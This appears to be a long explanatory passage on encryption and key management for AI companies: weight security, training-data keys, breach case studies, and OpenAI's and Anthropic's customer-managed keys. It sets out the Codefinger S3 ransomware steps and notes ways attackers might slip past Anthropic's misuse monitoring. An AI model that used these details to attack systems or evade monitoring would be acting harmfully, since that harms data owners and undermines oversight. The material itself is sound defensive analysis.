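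The TPM rule fits large AI companies less well. A TPM protects keys for the computer that contains it, while a cloud KMS keeps master keys in central HSMs that serve thousands of computers. An HSM normally offers stronger protection, but the rule mentions only the TPM. Regulators would have little reason to object to an HSM, though a company that uses one should be ready to explain why it is at least as safe as a TPM.

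The code also requires companies to give qualified model evaluators enough access to do their work. This access can include the model's internal calculations and a version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must protect the evaluations according to the security risk. A server can provide this access without giving evaluators the decryption key.

Signing the code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies that don't sign have to show by other means that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement. The security measures don't apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

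*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends encrypting weights, outputs and logs at rest and storing the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". An HSM that decrypts on demand has to be online whenever a program might need it, so a company that keeps its KMS offline is stricter than this guidance.

### What AI companies have disclosed

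Leading AI companies have publicly supported hardware protection for weights. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI chips, and that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft SL5 standard, though Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it.

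These statements are weaker evidence than a description of controls in use would be. OpenAI called for better technology, Google DeepMind set a condition for certain models, and the guide from Pattern Labs and Anthropic is a reference design that Anthropic may or may not follow. According to Gekker and colleagues, Microsoft was still working with OpenAI in 2026, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to production inference.

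Outside checks cover only part of the system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a third party has verified how Amazon's Nitro servers keep Amazon's operators out. The verification helps an AI company trust Amazon, but it doesn't show how many of the AI company's employees can decrypt the weights. Gekker and colleagues write that regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify compliance with AI security standards, and that no commercial testing team can fully imitate hackers working for the most capable states.

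Many of these assessments also share authors. Dan Lahav, a co-founder of Pattern Labs, helped write both RAND's 2024 report and the priorities paper by Gekker and colleagues. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, sells security assessments to AI companies and could profit if more companies had to buy them. The priorities paper discloses this, and RAND had independent reviewers check it.

When a company publishes nothing about a control, outsiders can't tell whether the control exists. The omission may be deliberate, because RAND recommends at SL4 that companies treat important details of their weight security as sensitive. A company could still let an independent auditor see the policies governing its encryption keys and publish the number of people who can decrypt the weights, without telling attackers how the system works.

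### Thousands of servers with readable weights

A popular model may run on thousands of servers, and an attacker needs the decrypted weights from only one of them, or from one group of servers if the model is split across several. A stronger cipher or a better key management service would not protect the decrypted copy on a running server.

Encryption leaves an attacker with fewer targets. Without it, a forgotten checkpoint, a stolen disk or a badly protected backup is as useful to them as a running server, and often easier to reach. RAND warns that a single less secure copy can defeat an otherwise comprehensive defence. If the company encrypts all its stored copies and protects their keys, it can concentrate on securing the running servers with trusted execution environments (TEEs) and limits on outgoing data.

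Limits on outgoing data are hard to set for a public service. For SL4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves a protected site each year to about 5% of the size of the weights. For a 2 TB model, that is 100 GB, so a thief would need five years to remove a 500 GB compressed copy. But 100 GB a year is about 3.2 kilobytes, or roughly 800 tokens, per second, which is far too little for a data centre that serves a popular chatbot.

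The company could apply the limit to each group of servers instead of the whole data centre. With 1,000 groups, it could send out 1,000 times as much text. An attacker who found a flaw in the software that all the groups run could then take a different piece of the model from each group and have a compressed copy of the whole model in less than two days.

Some of RAND's experts called this measure extremely useful, while others said it was ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use. It suits a model that a company uses only for its own research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They suggest saving bandwidth by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or by sending out only a plan for an experiment and having a less capable model outside the enclave run it.

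## Keys for training data

A company has to decrypt its training data, often several times, before it has any model weights to protect. Suppose a company is building a medical transcription model from recordings of consultations at 40 clinics. Programs clean the recordings, contractors type transcripts, and a training job reads both. Each stage needs decrypted data and usually runs under a different identity.

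### From collection to the training job

| Stage | What happens | Who can trigger decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Clinics upload recordings | Nobody, if the uploading program can write files but not read them |
| Cleaning | A program removes names and saves a new version | The program's role, and engineers who explore the data |
| Labelling | Contractors listen and type transcripts | The labelling service's role, on behalf of each contractor |
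| Storage | The files wait for a training job | Any role that has permission, whether or not it needs the data |
| Training | A job loads recordings and transcripts into memory | The job's role, and anyone who can start a job with that role |

A role can easily get more access than its stage requires. For Ground Truth, a labelling service now closed to new customers, AWS tells customers to let the labelling job's role encrypt, decrypt and re-encrypt with their master key. If the company uses one master key for the whole project, this role can decrypt any recording it can fetch from storage, even one that nobody sent for labelling. A separate key for each labelling batch would prevent this.

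Labelling often happens at another company, where a key policy can't protect readable copies. Mercor, which supplies training data to several AI developers, suffered a breach in 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed how those developers select and label their data.

A training job can involve several identities too. AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning* describes three for one type of job:

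- The caller, who starts the job, gives AWS's training service temporary permission to use the master key.
- The training service uses that permission to encrypt and decrypt the job's temporary files and checkpoints.
- The job's role reads the training data and saves the results.

The training service loses its permission when the job ends, but the role keeps its permission until somebody revokes it. An attacker who can take on the role between jobs can therefore read the dataset. In other kinds of training job, where the caller supplies the program, the caller can also make the program copy the data elsewhere, even if the key policy doesn't let the caller decrypt it directly.

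AWS suggests a condition that lets the role use the master key only through S3, Amazon's file storage service. The role then never receives a data key, so an attacker has to download each file through S3 and can't decrypt a stolen copy elsewhere. But S3 still decrypts every file the role is allowed to read.

The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends encrypting training data at rest, in transit and during processing. It also recommends sorting data by sensitivity, restricting access accordingly and processing data in secure enclaves (TEEs). None of its ten general practices covers how to divide keys or who should hold them, so a company could follow all ten and still encrypt every clinic's recordings with one key.

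### Encryption by the storage service or before upload

S3 encrypts every new file automatically. AWS's *Amazon S3 Encrypts New Objects By Default* explains that each file gets its own key, which S3 wraps with a root key. Anyone with permission to read a file receives it decrypted. A customer who wants a second check can choose a master key in the KMS, which requires callers to have permission for both the file and the key. According to AWS's *Protect Data at Rest Using Encryption*, a company that shares data between accounts needs its own master key anyway, because the default key works in only one account.

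The company can also encrypt the data on its own machines before uploading it.

| | S3's default key | The customer's master key in the KMS | Encryption before upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief needs in order to read a file | Permission to read the file | Permission to read the file and use the master key | The file and its data key |
| Where decryption happens | In S3 | In S3 | On the company's machines |
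| Smallest unit that can have its own key | A file | A file | Any part of a file |

AWS's *Advanced notice* gives the example of a table whose columns need different keys, which requires encrypting the data before upload. The medical company could encrypt patients' names and the transcripts with different keys and give the training job only the key for the transcripts.

If data is encrypted before upload, cloud analysis tools that read files through S3 would receive only ciphertext, and every program that uses the data would need its own decryption code and access to the data keys. For most datasets, a master key in the KMS is a reasonable compromise. Encryption before upload makes more sense for the most sensitive sources, or when the storage service has weak access controls.

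Some smaller clouds that rent out GPUs give customers little control over access to stored data. Scott Piper of the security company Wiz surveyed storage at six smaller cloud providers, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec. Only three let customers limit a credential to reading or to one bucket, and only two offered logs of access to the stored data. If a company copies its training data to one of the three providers without these credential limits, a single stolen credential could open every bucket it has there.

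### Separate keys for sources, contributors and projects

The company can narrow a key's scope to one clinic, one project or even one patient. The cost of these keys depends more on the number of files than on their size. Suppose the dataset has 500 million clips of 100 KB each, or 50 TB in total, and S3 encrypts each clip as a separate file. S3 calls the KMS every time a program reads a file. Reading the dataset once costs $1,500 in KMS charges at AWS's price of $0.03 per 10,000 requests, and takes almost 14 hours at the default quota of 10,000 requests per second.

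S3 can make fewer calls to the KMS by using a bucket key, a short-lived key that it gets from the KMS and uses for many files. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* reports savings of up to 99% on KMS request costs. The customer loses some control, because requests that reuse a bucket key aren't checked against the key policy, and the KMS log names the bucket instead of the individual file.

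S3 shares a bucket key only among files under the same master key, so dividing a dataset among many master keys reduces the savings. S3 also fetches a separate bucket key for each requester, and AWS reports that customers saved less than they expected when their tools opened many separate sessions. Simon Data, a company with several master keys in the same buckets, still cut its monthly KMS spending by over 80%, according to AWS.

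Packing the clips into 1 GB files solves the cost problem without bucket keys. The dataset becomes 50,000 files, and reading it once costs 15 cents in KMS charges. But each packed file contains clips from many patients, and S3 encrypts the whole file with one key. To keep a separate key for each patient, the company has to encrypt each patient's clips before packing them.

Unwrapping one key for each of a million patients takes 100 seconds at the default quota and costs $3. But training jobs usually shuffle their data, so each machine may need every key. If 1,000 machines unwrapped all the keys separately, they would make a billion requests, which would take about 28 hours and cost $3,000. One program could instead unwrap the keys and pass them to the machines, but an attacker who took over that program could read the whole dataset.

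A simpler method is to decrypt the clips once and save a temporary training copy encrypted with a single key for the job. The job then runs quickly, and the company can destroy that key afterwards. Until it does, destroying a patient's own key leaves that patient's clips readable in the copy.

### A deletion request

Suppose a patient asks the company to delete her 12 recordings, which it encrypted with a key used only for her. The company destroys her key to erase the recordings and their backups.

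Deleting a patient's key makes their recordings unrecoverable only if the company planned for it. Envelope encryption normally stores the wrapped data key beside the data, so every backup of a recording would also contain the patient's wrapped key. The master key could still unwrap it, and the company can't destroy the master key without losing other patients' recordings. The company should keep the wrapped keys in a separate table, where it can delete one patient's entry. If it keeps backups of that table for 30 days, the recordings remain recoverable for up to 30 days after the deletion.

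| What the company has | Effect of destroying the patient's key | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings and their backups | They become unreadable | Wait for backups of the key table to expire |
| Decrypted copies on an engineer's machine or at the labelling company | None | Find and delete them |
| Transcripts and packed training files under other keys | None | Delete or rewrite them without her data |
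| Checkpoints and models trained on her data | None | Retrain without her data, or keep a model that has learned from it |

The deletion can easily miss derived files because they often have different keys. AWS lets a training job use one master key for its input and another for its output. The output of the reinforcement learning jobs described above includes checkpoints and records of what the model did during training, and those records could quote the patient's words. The NSA and its partners recommend giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. A company that applies the same principle to deletion should record which derived files came from which patients, because it can't reconstruct those links from the keys later.

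Destroying a key also doesn't change the weights of a trained model. NSA and its partners warn of model inversion, in which an attacker studies a model's outputs to recover details of its training data. Differential privacy, which adds measured noise, can limit what a model reveals about any one person. But the company has to choose it before training, and the noise can make the model less accurate.

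The agencies' advice also complicates deletion. They recommend storing training data, where feasible, in a signed database that only allows additions, so that nobody can secretly change old records, but they acknowledge that a company may need to delete old material. Using a separate key for each patient helps to reconcile these aims, because the company can destroy the key and leave the encrypted recording in the database. However, if the database also holds a hash of the original recording, anyone with a copy of that recording can confirm that the company once had it.

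### Microsoft's public storage link

In June 2023, Wiz found a GitHub page where Microsoft's AI researchers offered image-recognition models for download. The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a credential included in a web address. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* reports that the token gave access to the entire storage account, exposing 38 TB of private data, including backups of two employees' computers. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

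The token also let visitors delete and overwrite files. The models were in a format that can run code when a program loads it, so an attacker could have replaced them with malicious versions. The token first appeared on GitHub in July 2020, with an expiry date in October 2021. The day after it expired, somebody extended it to October 2051.

Microsoft revoked the token two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft (2023) said the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. Microsoft's scanner had already found the link but wrongly marked it as a false alarm. Neither company reported whether anyone else had used the token. Microsoft's cloud, Azure, doesn't record the creation of such tokens, and customers have to turn on logging to see who uses them.

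Encryption at rest didn't help, because Azure decrypts files for anyone with a token that grants read access. Encrypting the backups before upload would have protected them, as long as the keys weren't stored in the same account. Wiz recommends a separate storage account for public files, which would have protected the backups even with the same overly broad token. A read-only token would have prevented tampering but not copying. Microsoft recommends tokens that last an hour or less, which works for a program that can request new ones but not for a permanent download link.

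A more recent breach shows the limits of read-only access. In *An update on our recent security incident* (November 2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, traces the breach to a credential it had issued to Fireworks, an AI infrastructure company that exposed the credential. According to Foma (2026), the attacker used the credential to copy records of coding sessions that Cursor was allowed to use for training. A few records contained other credentials, which let the attacker into internal systems. Removing those credentials before storing the records would have prevented the attacker from using them to get in.

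### Codefinger

Attackers can also use encryption to lock owners out of their own data. In January 2025, Halcyon's *Abusing AWS Native Services* (2025) described two recent victims of a group it called Codefinger. Halcyon didn't identify them as AI companies, but the method works on any training data in S3:

1. The attackers find or steal AWS credentials that can read and write files in S3.
2. They generate a 256-bit encryption key on their own computer.
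3. They have S3 encrypt the files with that key, using a feature that lets callers provide their own keys. S3 doesn't keep the key afterwards.
4. They schedule the files for deletion within seven days and leave a ransom note.

AWS's log contains only a fingerprint of the key, which isn't enough to reconstruct it. Encrypting the data before upload wouldn't have stopped the attack, because S3 would have encrypted the ciphertext a second time.

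AWS's *Preventing unintended encryption of Amazon S3 objects* attributes the encryption to attackers using stolen long-term credentials, not to a flaw in AWS. AWS automatically blocks many of these attempts, but it can't reliably distinguish them from legitimate use. It mainly recommends replacing long-term credentials with temporary ones.

Halcyon knew of no way to recover the data without paying the ransom, but CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Campaign Targeting Amazon Web Services S3 Buckets* (2025) notes that victims could restore their files if they had turned on versioning, which keeps old copies. An attacker who can change the deletion rules may be able to delete those copies too, so a backup in a separate account is safer.

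According to AWS's *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), the company began disabling caller-provided keys on 6 April 2026 for new buckets, and for existing buckets in accounts with no files encrypted that way. An attacker with permission to change a bucket's encryption settings can re-enable these keys, unless a company-wide rule forbids their use. Even if the keys are blocked, an attacker with full access to the files could download them, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

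A training job needs to read the original recordings but not overwrite them. If the company gives the job's role read-only access to them and saves results in a different bucket, an attacker with that role's credential could still copy the recordings, but couldn't encrypt or delete the originals.

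## Encryption keys held by business customers

An AI company normally holds the master keys for everything it stores, including its customers' conversations. A business that discusses mergers or patients with a chatbot may want to hold the master key for its own data, so that it can later cut off the AI company's access. OpenAI offers this as Enterprise Key Management (EKM) for ChatGPT Enterprise and its API. Anthropic offers customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) to eligible organisations on Claude Enterprise and on the Claude Platform, its service for developers. In both systems, the customer creates a master key in its own cloud account and gives the AI company permission to use it.

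### A message's path to storage and back

Suppose a bank uses ChatGPT Enterprise and keeps its master key in Amazon's KMS. On Monday, an employee asks ChatGPT about a planned merger. OpenAI stores the conversation using envelope encryption:

1. The question arrives over TLS. OpenAI decrypts it and runs the model, so its servers have both the question and the answer in readable form.
2. OpenAI generates a data key, unless it already has a current one in memory.
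3. OpenAI takes on a role that the bank created for it in AWS, and asks the bank's KMS to wrap the new data key.
4. OpenAI encrypts the conversation with the data key and stores the wrapped key beside it.

On Friday, the employee reopens the conversation:

5. OpenAI fetches the encrypted conversation and the wrapped key.
6. If the data key isn't in memory, OpenAI sends the wrapped key to the bank's KMS, which checks OpenAI's permission and returns the data key.
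7. OpenAI decrypts the conversation, shows it to the employee and keeps the data key in memory for up to an hour.

OpenAI never receives the master key, but it has the readable text in step 1, before anyone has used the bank's key, and again in step 7.

### What the customer permits

| Customer's cloud | What OpenAI asks for | What Anthropic asks for |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Encrypt and decrypt | Encrypt, decrypt and read the key's description |
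| Google Cloud | Encrypt and decrypt | Encrypt, decrypt and view the key's settings |
| Azure | Encrypt and decrypt with an RSA key | Wrap and unwrap with an RSA key of at least 3,072 bits |
| Oracle (OpenAI's API only) | Encrypt, decrypt and read the vault and key | Not offered |

Neither company needs permission to change the key's policy or delete the key. Both ask for RSA keys in Azure's ordinary key vaults because those vaults hold public-key pairs instead of symmetric keys.

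Each AI company uses one cloud identity for many customers, so a customer needs a way to tie its permission to its own account. Otherwise, a bank's rival with an OpenAI account might register the bank's AWS role as its own and have OpenAI use the bank's key for the rival. OpenAI therefore has AWS customers write their OpenAI organisation ID into the role's rules, and includes that ID when it takes on the role. This works as long as OpenAI doesn't let one customer register another's ID.

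Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with AWS KMS* describes using an encryption context for the same purpose. The KMS ties this label to each wrapped data key, and a caller must supply it again to unwrap the key. The customer's key policy accepts only requests labelled with the customer's Anthropic organisation ID, and the customer can restrict the policy further to particular workspaces.

Customers can easily give too much access to their keys by accident. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure AWS KMS for CMEK* warned against entering Anthropic's account number in AWS's key creation form. The form would let Anthropic's whole account use the key, instead of a single role, and would add permission to re-encrypt and to create data keys. It would also leave out the encryption context. Anthropic's test of the key would still succeed, so the customer might never notice. Anthropic also tells customers to copy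 its role name only from its website, because a forged email could persuade an administrator to authorise an attacker's role, though the attacker would still need the wrapped data keys from Anthropic's storage.

### What the logs record

Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* says that the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key, but this depends on the customer's settings. Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Google Cloud KMS* says that Google leaves logs of key use off by default, and Anthropic's *Set up CMEK with Azure Key Vault* says that Azure keeps no record until the customer adds a diagnostic setting.

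Even a complete KMS log omits most reads of customer data, because a provider with a data key in memory can decrypt data without calling the KMS. OpenAI tells customers to expect far fewer KMS requests than messages. Requests jump when cached keys expire or when an employee continues a long conversation that used several older keys.

Anthropic keeps a separate record of its employees' access. Anthropic's *Access Transparency* describes what reaches the customer:

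| Event | In the customer's KMS log? | In Anthropic's access record? |
|---|---|---|
| The model processes a prompt | No | No |
| An automated safety system reads a conversation | Only if it needs to unwrap a data key | No |
| An Anthropic employee views a conversation | Only if the system needs to unwrap a data key | Yes, within two business days |
| Anthropic keeps a copy outside the customer's key | Only if the system needs to unwrap a data key | Yes, within two business days |

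Each entry in the record gives the time, the message's ID, the Anthropic employee's department and a reason, but not the employee's name. The record covers the API and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, when Claude Code uses an API key. It doesn't cover ordinary Claude Enterprise chats, so a company that uses only those can hold the master key and still not find out when an Anthropic employee reads its conversations.

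Customers also depend on Anthropic to make the entries. A signed log, still in beta, lets customers check that nobody has changed or deleted an entry, but not that Anthropic recorded every view.

### OpenAI's two rotation intervals

OpenAI gives conflicting answers about how often it replaces data keys. According to one answer in its FAQ, it gets a new data key for encryption every 24 hours and refreshes its keys for decryption every hour. According to another, it rotates each data key about every 60 minutes, so that a stolen key would expose only an hour's data.

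The hourly figure probably describes the cache. OpenAI says it checks cached keys against the customer's KMS every hour, so it could encrypt new data with the same key all day while confirming each hour that it still has permission. That would explain why revocation takes up to an hour, but it would also mean that a stolen data key exposes a day's conversations rather than an hour's. For customers, 24 hours is the safer planning assumption unless OpenAI says otherwise. They could test how long each key is used by sending messages steadily from a test workspace and timing the encryption requests in their KMS log, although the pattern would be harder to read if several OpenAI servers create their own keys.

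How often the data key changes also affects how easily a customer could spot someone reading its whole history. If OpenAI used one data key at a time for the bank, reading a year of conversations would take 8,760 unwrapping requests with hourly keys but only 365 with daily keys, which the bank could easily mistake for normal activity on a busy morning.

### How the two services compare

Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* sets out the current terms. The lists of covered data and disabled features below come from its June 2026 version, so some entries may have changed.

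| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Covered by the customer's key | Conversations, custom GPTs, batch files, fine-tuned models and stored API responses | Messages, attachments, files, tool settings and backups |
| Not covered | No list in the overview or FAQ | Caches, data kept for under 24 hours, audit logs, telemetry, and prompts tested in the developer console |
| Features lost | All alpha and beta features | Agents' memory and "dreaming", and structured outputs with most models |
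| Where the key can be | No regional limit stated; accepts AWS keys that work in several regions | Any commercial AWS region or Google Cloud location; single-region keys only on AWS |
| Older data | API customers start a new project, so older projects don't change | Stays under Anthropic's own keys |
| Replacing the key | Makes the old data inaccessible | Not possible; the customer has to start a new workspace |

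Structured outputs force a model's answer into a fixed format that other software can read. In June, Anthropic supported them for customers using their own encryption key only on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A company whose software depends on structured outputs should test the models it uses before it commits to using its own key, because it can't remove the key afterwards.

In June, Anthropic offered customer-managed encryption keys only in US regions. It has since relaxed this rule, so a European bank can now keep its key in Frankfurt. This doesn't keep the bank's conversations there, because the key management service in Frankfurt sends the data key to Anthropic, which decrypts the conversations on its own servers. In June, Anthropic did all of this decryption in the United States. It also excluded organisations that use its arrangement for US health data, but planned to support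 them later.

Anthropic's products also differ in how much one key covers. On the Claude Platform, each workspace can have its own key, so a company can use separate keys for its legal and customer service departments. A Claude Enterprise organisation can have only one key.

#### Replacing a key

Both companies support rotation within the same key, which leaves old data readable. Switching to a different key can make old data unreadable, because the new master key can't unwrap data keys that the old one wrapped.

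OpenAI's instructions also conflict on whether a customer can keep its ChatGPT workspace after revoking a key. OpenAI's FAQ offers to point the existing workspace at a new key if the customer confirms that it wants to revoke the old one. Some conversations in the workspace are then readable and others are not. OpenAI's *EKM KMS key lifecycle* says the company will set up a new workspace and won't reuse the old one. A customer should get a definite answer from OpenAI before planning either route.

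AWS customers can also accidentally revoke their own access through an alias, which is a name that points to a key. OpenAI accepts aliases, and pointing one at a new key revokes access to every older conversation. An administrator who does this may think they have only rotated the key.

### Keys on Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms

Amazon Bedrock lets customers run and adapt models from several companies. By default, AWS encrypts the adapted models with keys it owns, and customers can't view those keys or audit their use. A customer that wants to log key use and be able to revoke access can instead choose a master key in its own account.

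Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys* covers Gemini Notebook Enterprise, which answers questions about a company's documents. The limits resemble Anthropic's. Customers can rotate a key but not switch to a different one, and they can't add their own key to a notebook they created without one. A company that runs a trial without its own key may therefore have to recreate its notebooks later.

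Microsoft encrypts data in Azure's text analysis service, Language, with keys that Microsoft manages unless the customer supplies its own. As on the other two platforms, encryption is on by default, but customers must choose to hold the key themselves.

On cloud AI platforms such as Amazon Bedrock, one company usually runs both the AI service and the key management service (KMS). A Bedrock customer that keeps its master key in Amazon's KMS can use the key to restrict Amazon's AI service, but still trusts Amazon to enforce the restriction. By contrast, a bank that uses OpenAI with a key in Amazon's KMS can withdraw OpenAI's access through Amazon, a separate company.

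Encryption key management for Claude depends on which company runs the customer's version. Google Cloud offers an Anthropic-managed version that supports customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK) and a separate Google-managed version. For the Google-managed version and for Claude on Amazon Bedrock, the cloud company handles the data, and its own rules on keys and retention apply.

### One hour after revocation

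Suppose the bank disables its master key at 14:00. An OpenAI server unwrapped data keys A, B and C at 13:05, 13:40 and 13:59 and still has them in memory. It hasn't used key D that day. Each key encrypts a different conversation.

| Time | What happens | Conversations the server can read |
|---|---|---|
| 13:59 | The master key works normally | A, B, C and D |
| 14:00 | The bank disables the master key, and the KMS refuses to unwrap D | A, B and C |
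| 14:05 | Key A expires, and the KMS refuses to unwrap it again | B and C |
| 14:40 | Key B expires | C |
| 14:59 | Key C expires | None |

This example assumes the KMS stops immediately. AWS's *Enable and disable keys* describes the change as nearly immediate, but any delay in the customer's cloud would add to OpenAI's hour.

Employees may also keep writing after 14:00. OpenAI can save their messages with a data key it still has in memory, and those messages become unreadable along with the rest. If OpenAI checks the data key against the KMS every hour, using a 24-hour key for new messages doesn't extend this period to a day.

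By 15:00, employees can't read or search their old conversations, and their custom GPTs have stopped working. A business that uses the API loses access to its old batch files, stored responses and fine-tuned models. API customers can check that the revocation worked without waiting an hour, by asking OpenAI to test the key. If the test fails, access will end as cached keys expire.

Anthropic also gives a limit of about an hour, and in June it warned that requests already in progress might still succeed. Someone could copy a great deal of text in an hour, so if the bank is responding to a stolen employee password, it should suspend that employee's account first and then decide whether to stop the whole workspace.

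#### Turning the key back on

AWS treats disabling a key as temporary, and the owner can easily undo it. The provider still has the wrapped data keys, so in principle the same master key can unwrap them again. But OpenAI advises against testing revocation on a live workspace because this will "permanently render existing data inaccessible". In June, Anthropic also warned that disabling a key would make data permanently inaccessible, although its current terms rule out recovery only if the customer deletes the key.

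Disabling an encryption key does not in itself make the data unrecoverable. If the loss is permanent, the cause must be how the provider's software responds to the disabled key. OpenAI recommends testing revocation in a separate trial workspace. A customer should also turn the key back on there to find out, before an emergency, whether the data becomes accessible again.

### Deleting a key by mistake

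An engineer at a bank is clearing out unused encryption keys. The bank's own programs don't use the key called "test-ekm"; only OpenAI's account does. The engineer schedules it for deletion.

AWS waits at least seven days before deleting a key, but the key stops working as soon as someone schedules the deletion. The bank's workspace therefore fails within about an hour, which alerts the bank while it can still cancel the deletion. The risk is greater for a workspace that nobody opens during the waiting period, such as an archive from a finished legal case, because the failure may go unnoticed until the key is gone.

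Once AWS has deleted the key, nobody can recover the conversations. OpenAI's backups don't help if they contain the same wrapped keys. Anthropic confirms that its backups and snapshots are also encrypted under the customer's key. If either company kept a spare copy of the master key, it could recover the conversations, but the customer couldn't rely on revocation to cut off the company's access.

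The bank can reduce this risk without weakening its control:

- It can label the key clearly and forbid ordinary administrators to delete it.
- It can disable the key before deleting it, and set an alarm for any attempt to use it, as AWS recommends.
- It can export important conversations and encrypt them with a different key.

For Azure customers, Anthropic requires purge protection, which prevents anyone from permanently destroying a deleted key until a waiting period has ended.

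OpenAI has no procedure for returning a workspace that uses Enterprise Key Management (EKM) to ordinary encryption. A company that wants to leave EKM has to start a new workspace, and should keep the key to the old workspace until it no longer needs anything stored there.

### Imported and external keys

OpenAI uses "bring your own key" for any master key in the customer's own KMS, including one that the cloud company's HSM generated. Many cloud companies use the phrase more narrowly, for a key that the customer generates elsewhere and imports.

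| Where the master key is | What the customer gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generated in the cloud KMS | Simple setup, with no key material to look after | Deleting it destroys the only usable copy |
| Imported into the cloud KMS | A spare copy outside the cloud, which the customer can import again | The cloud company's HSM can use the key, and a thief may find the spare |
| Kept in the customer's own HSM | The customer can refuse requests that the cloud company forwards | If the HSM or its connection fails, the AI service can't read stored data once cached keys expire |

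OpenAI supports keys held outside the customer's cloud key management service (KMS). It sends its request to the KMS, which forwards it to the external system, and OpenAI can't tell whether the key is held there or in the KMS. Customers following Anthropic's instructions for AWS and Google Cloud choose a key that the cloud KMS generates.

An external key is most useful to a customer who distrusts the cloud company, for example because a government could order that company to unwrap data keys. It adds little protection against the AI provider, which receives the same data key and decrypts the same conversations whether the master key is stored in the cloud or on the customer's premises.

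### How much control the customer has

Anthropic says the master key "stays under your control", and this is true of the key, but the customer has much less control over the data. The provider receives the customer's prompts in readable form no matter who holds the key. Anyone with permission to decrypt stored conversations can also make a copy that the key doesn't protect.

Anthropic says that in rare cases, such as a confirmed safety violation, it preserves copies of specific messages by encrypting them again with a key other than the customer's, so that an investigation can continue even if the customer revokes access. It records each copy for the customer.

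A customer-managed key protects against some dangers. A thief needs more than a copy of the provider's disks or backups, and a customer who leaves can make forgotten copies unreadable by destroying the key, without trusting the provider to find them all. The key offers less protection against a court order served on the provider, because the provider can decrypt stored conversations for as long as it has permission to use the key. The customer might see the extra KMS requests but couldn't easily tell them from ordinary use.

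Zero data retention is safer than a customer-held key because the provider discards prompts and answers after responding, leaving nothing for a stolen key to decrypt. The Claude Platform doesn't let customers combine the two in the usual arrangement, because a workspace with a customer-held key has to retain data. A business that already has zero retention could therefore expose more data by adding a key. Only a system that the provider can't read would also protect prompts during processing.

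### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In 2026, Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention as standard for its most capable models. Starting with Claude Fable 5, it required 30 days of storage because attackers can split a harmful project across many sessions and accounts. Each request may look innocent, so Anthropic's detection systems have to compare requests over time.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that businesses objected to the retention requirement because it made these models hard to use with sensitive information. In early September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a compromise that lets customers keep the activity records in their own Amazon, Google or Microsoft storage, under their own encryption keys, while Anthropic runs the automated misuse detection.

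The system works in four steps:

1. An employee or program sends a prompt, and Claude answers it on the provider's servers as usual.
2. The records needed for monitoring go to the customer's storage.
3. Automated systems examine a rolling window of these records for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or use of a stolen credential.
4. If they find something, they alert the customer, whose own staff investigate.

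Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options. If a company turns on only the first two, Anthropic's staff may still review its data. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and for each time the monitoring system reads the data.

This arrangement gives the customer more control than CMEK alone, because the records are stored in the customer's own account, where it can set the access rules and log every read. Anthropic's software still has to read the records to find patterns in them. If the customer revoked the key, the monitoring software could no longer read older records, and Anthropic would have a reason to suspend the service, since it offers these models on condition that the monitoring works.

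Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that under this arrangement a customer's security team has to staff the queue of alerts, and that Anthropic hasn't disclosed the length of the monitoring window, so customers can't judge whether an attacker could avoid detection by working slowly. An intruder who controls the customer's cloud account might be able to delete the records of their own misuse, unless the customer keeps them in a separate account. If the customer itself is misusing the model, the alerts go to the people responsible for the misuse.

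By early December 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* listed the new system among its available API arrangements. Under this system, Anthropic refuses new batch jobs and doesn't run its managed agents, both of which need stored data. Adding a customer-managed key also turns off structured outputs with the most capable models. Anthropic may still keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years under its zero-retention arrangements, and it states no exception for the new system. A customer who wants all its records in its own account may want to ask Anthropic when that rule would apply.

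According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, eligible customers have zero retention for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026. After that date, AWS will keep all their traffic with those models for up to 30 days. AWS still describes customer-managed keys and customer-owned storage for that traffic as planned features.

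## Encrypting conversations so that the provider cannot read them

Even when a business holds its own master key, the provider's servers can read every prompt it sends. Several companies now run AI services that keep each prompt encrypted until it reaches a trusted execution environment (TEE), so the provider's staff and ordinary servers handle only ciphertext.

### Where the encryption ends

Ordinary TLS ends at the provider's servers, often at a load balancer, which decrypts the prompt. The provider may encrypt the prompt again before passing it on, but can read, log or copy it wherever its machines decrypt it.

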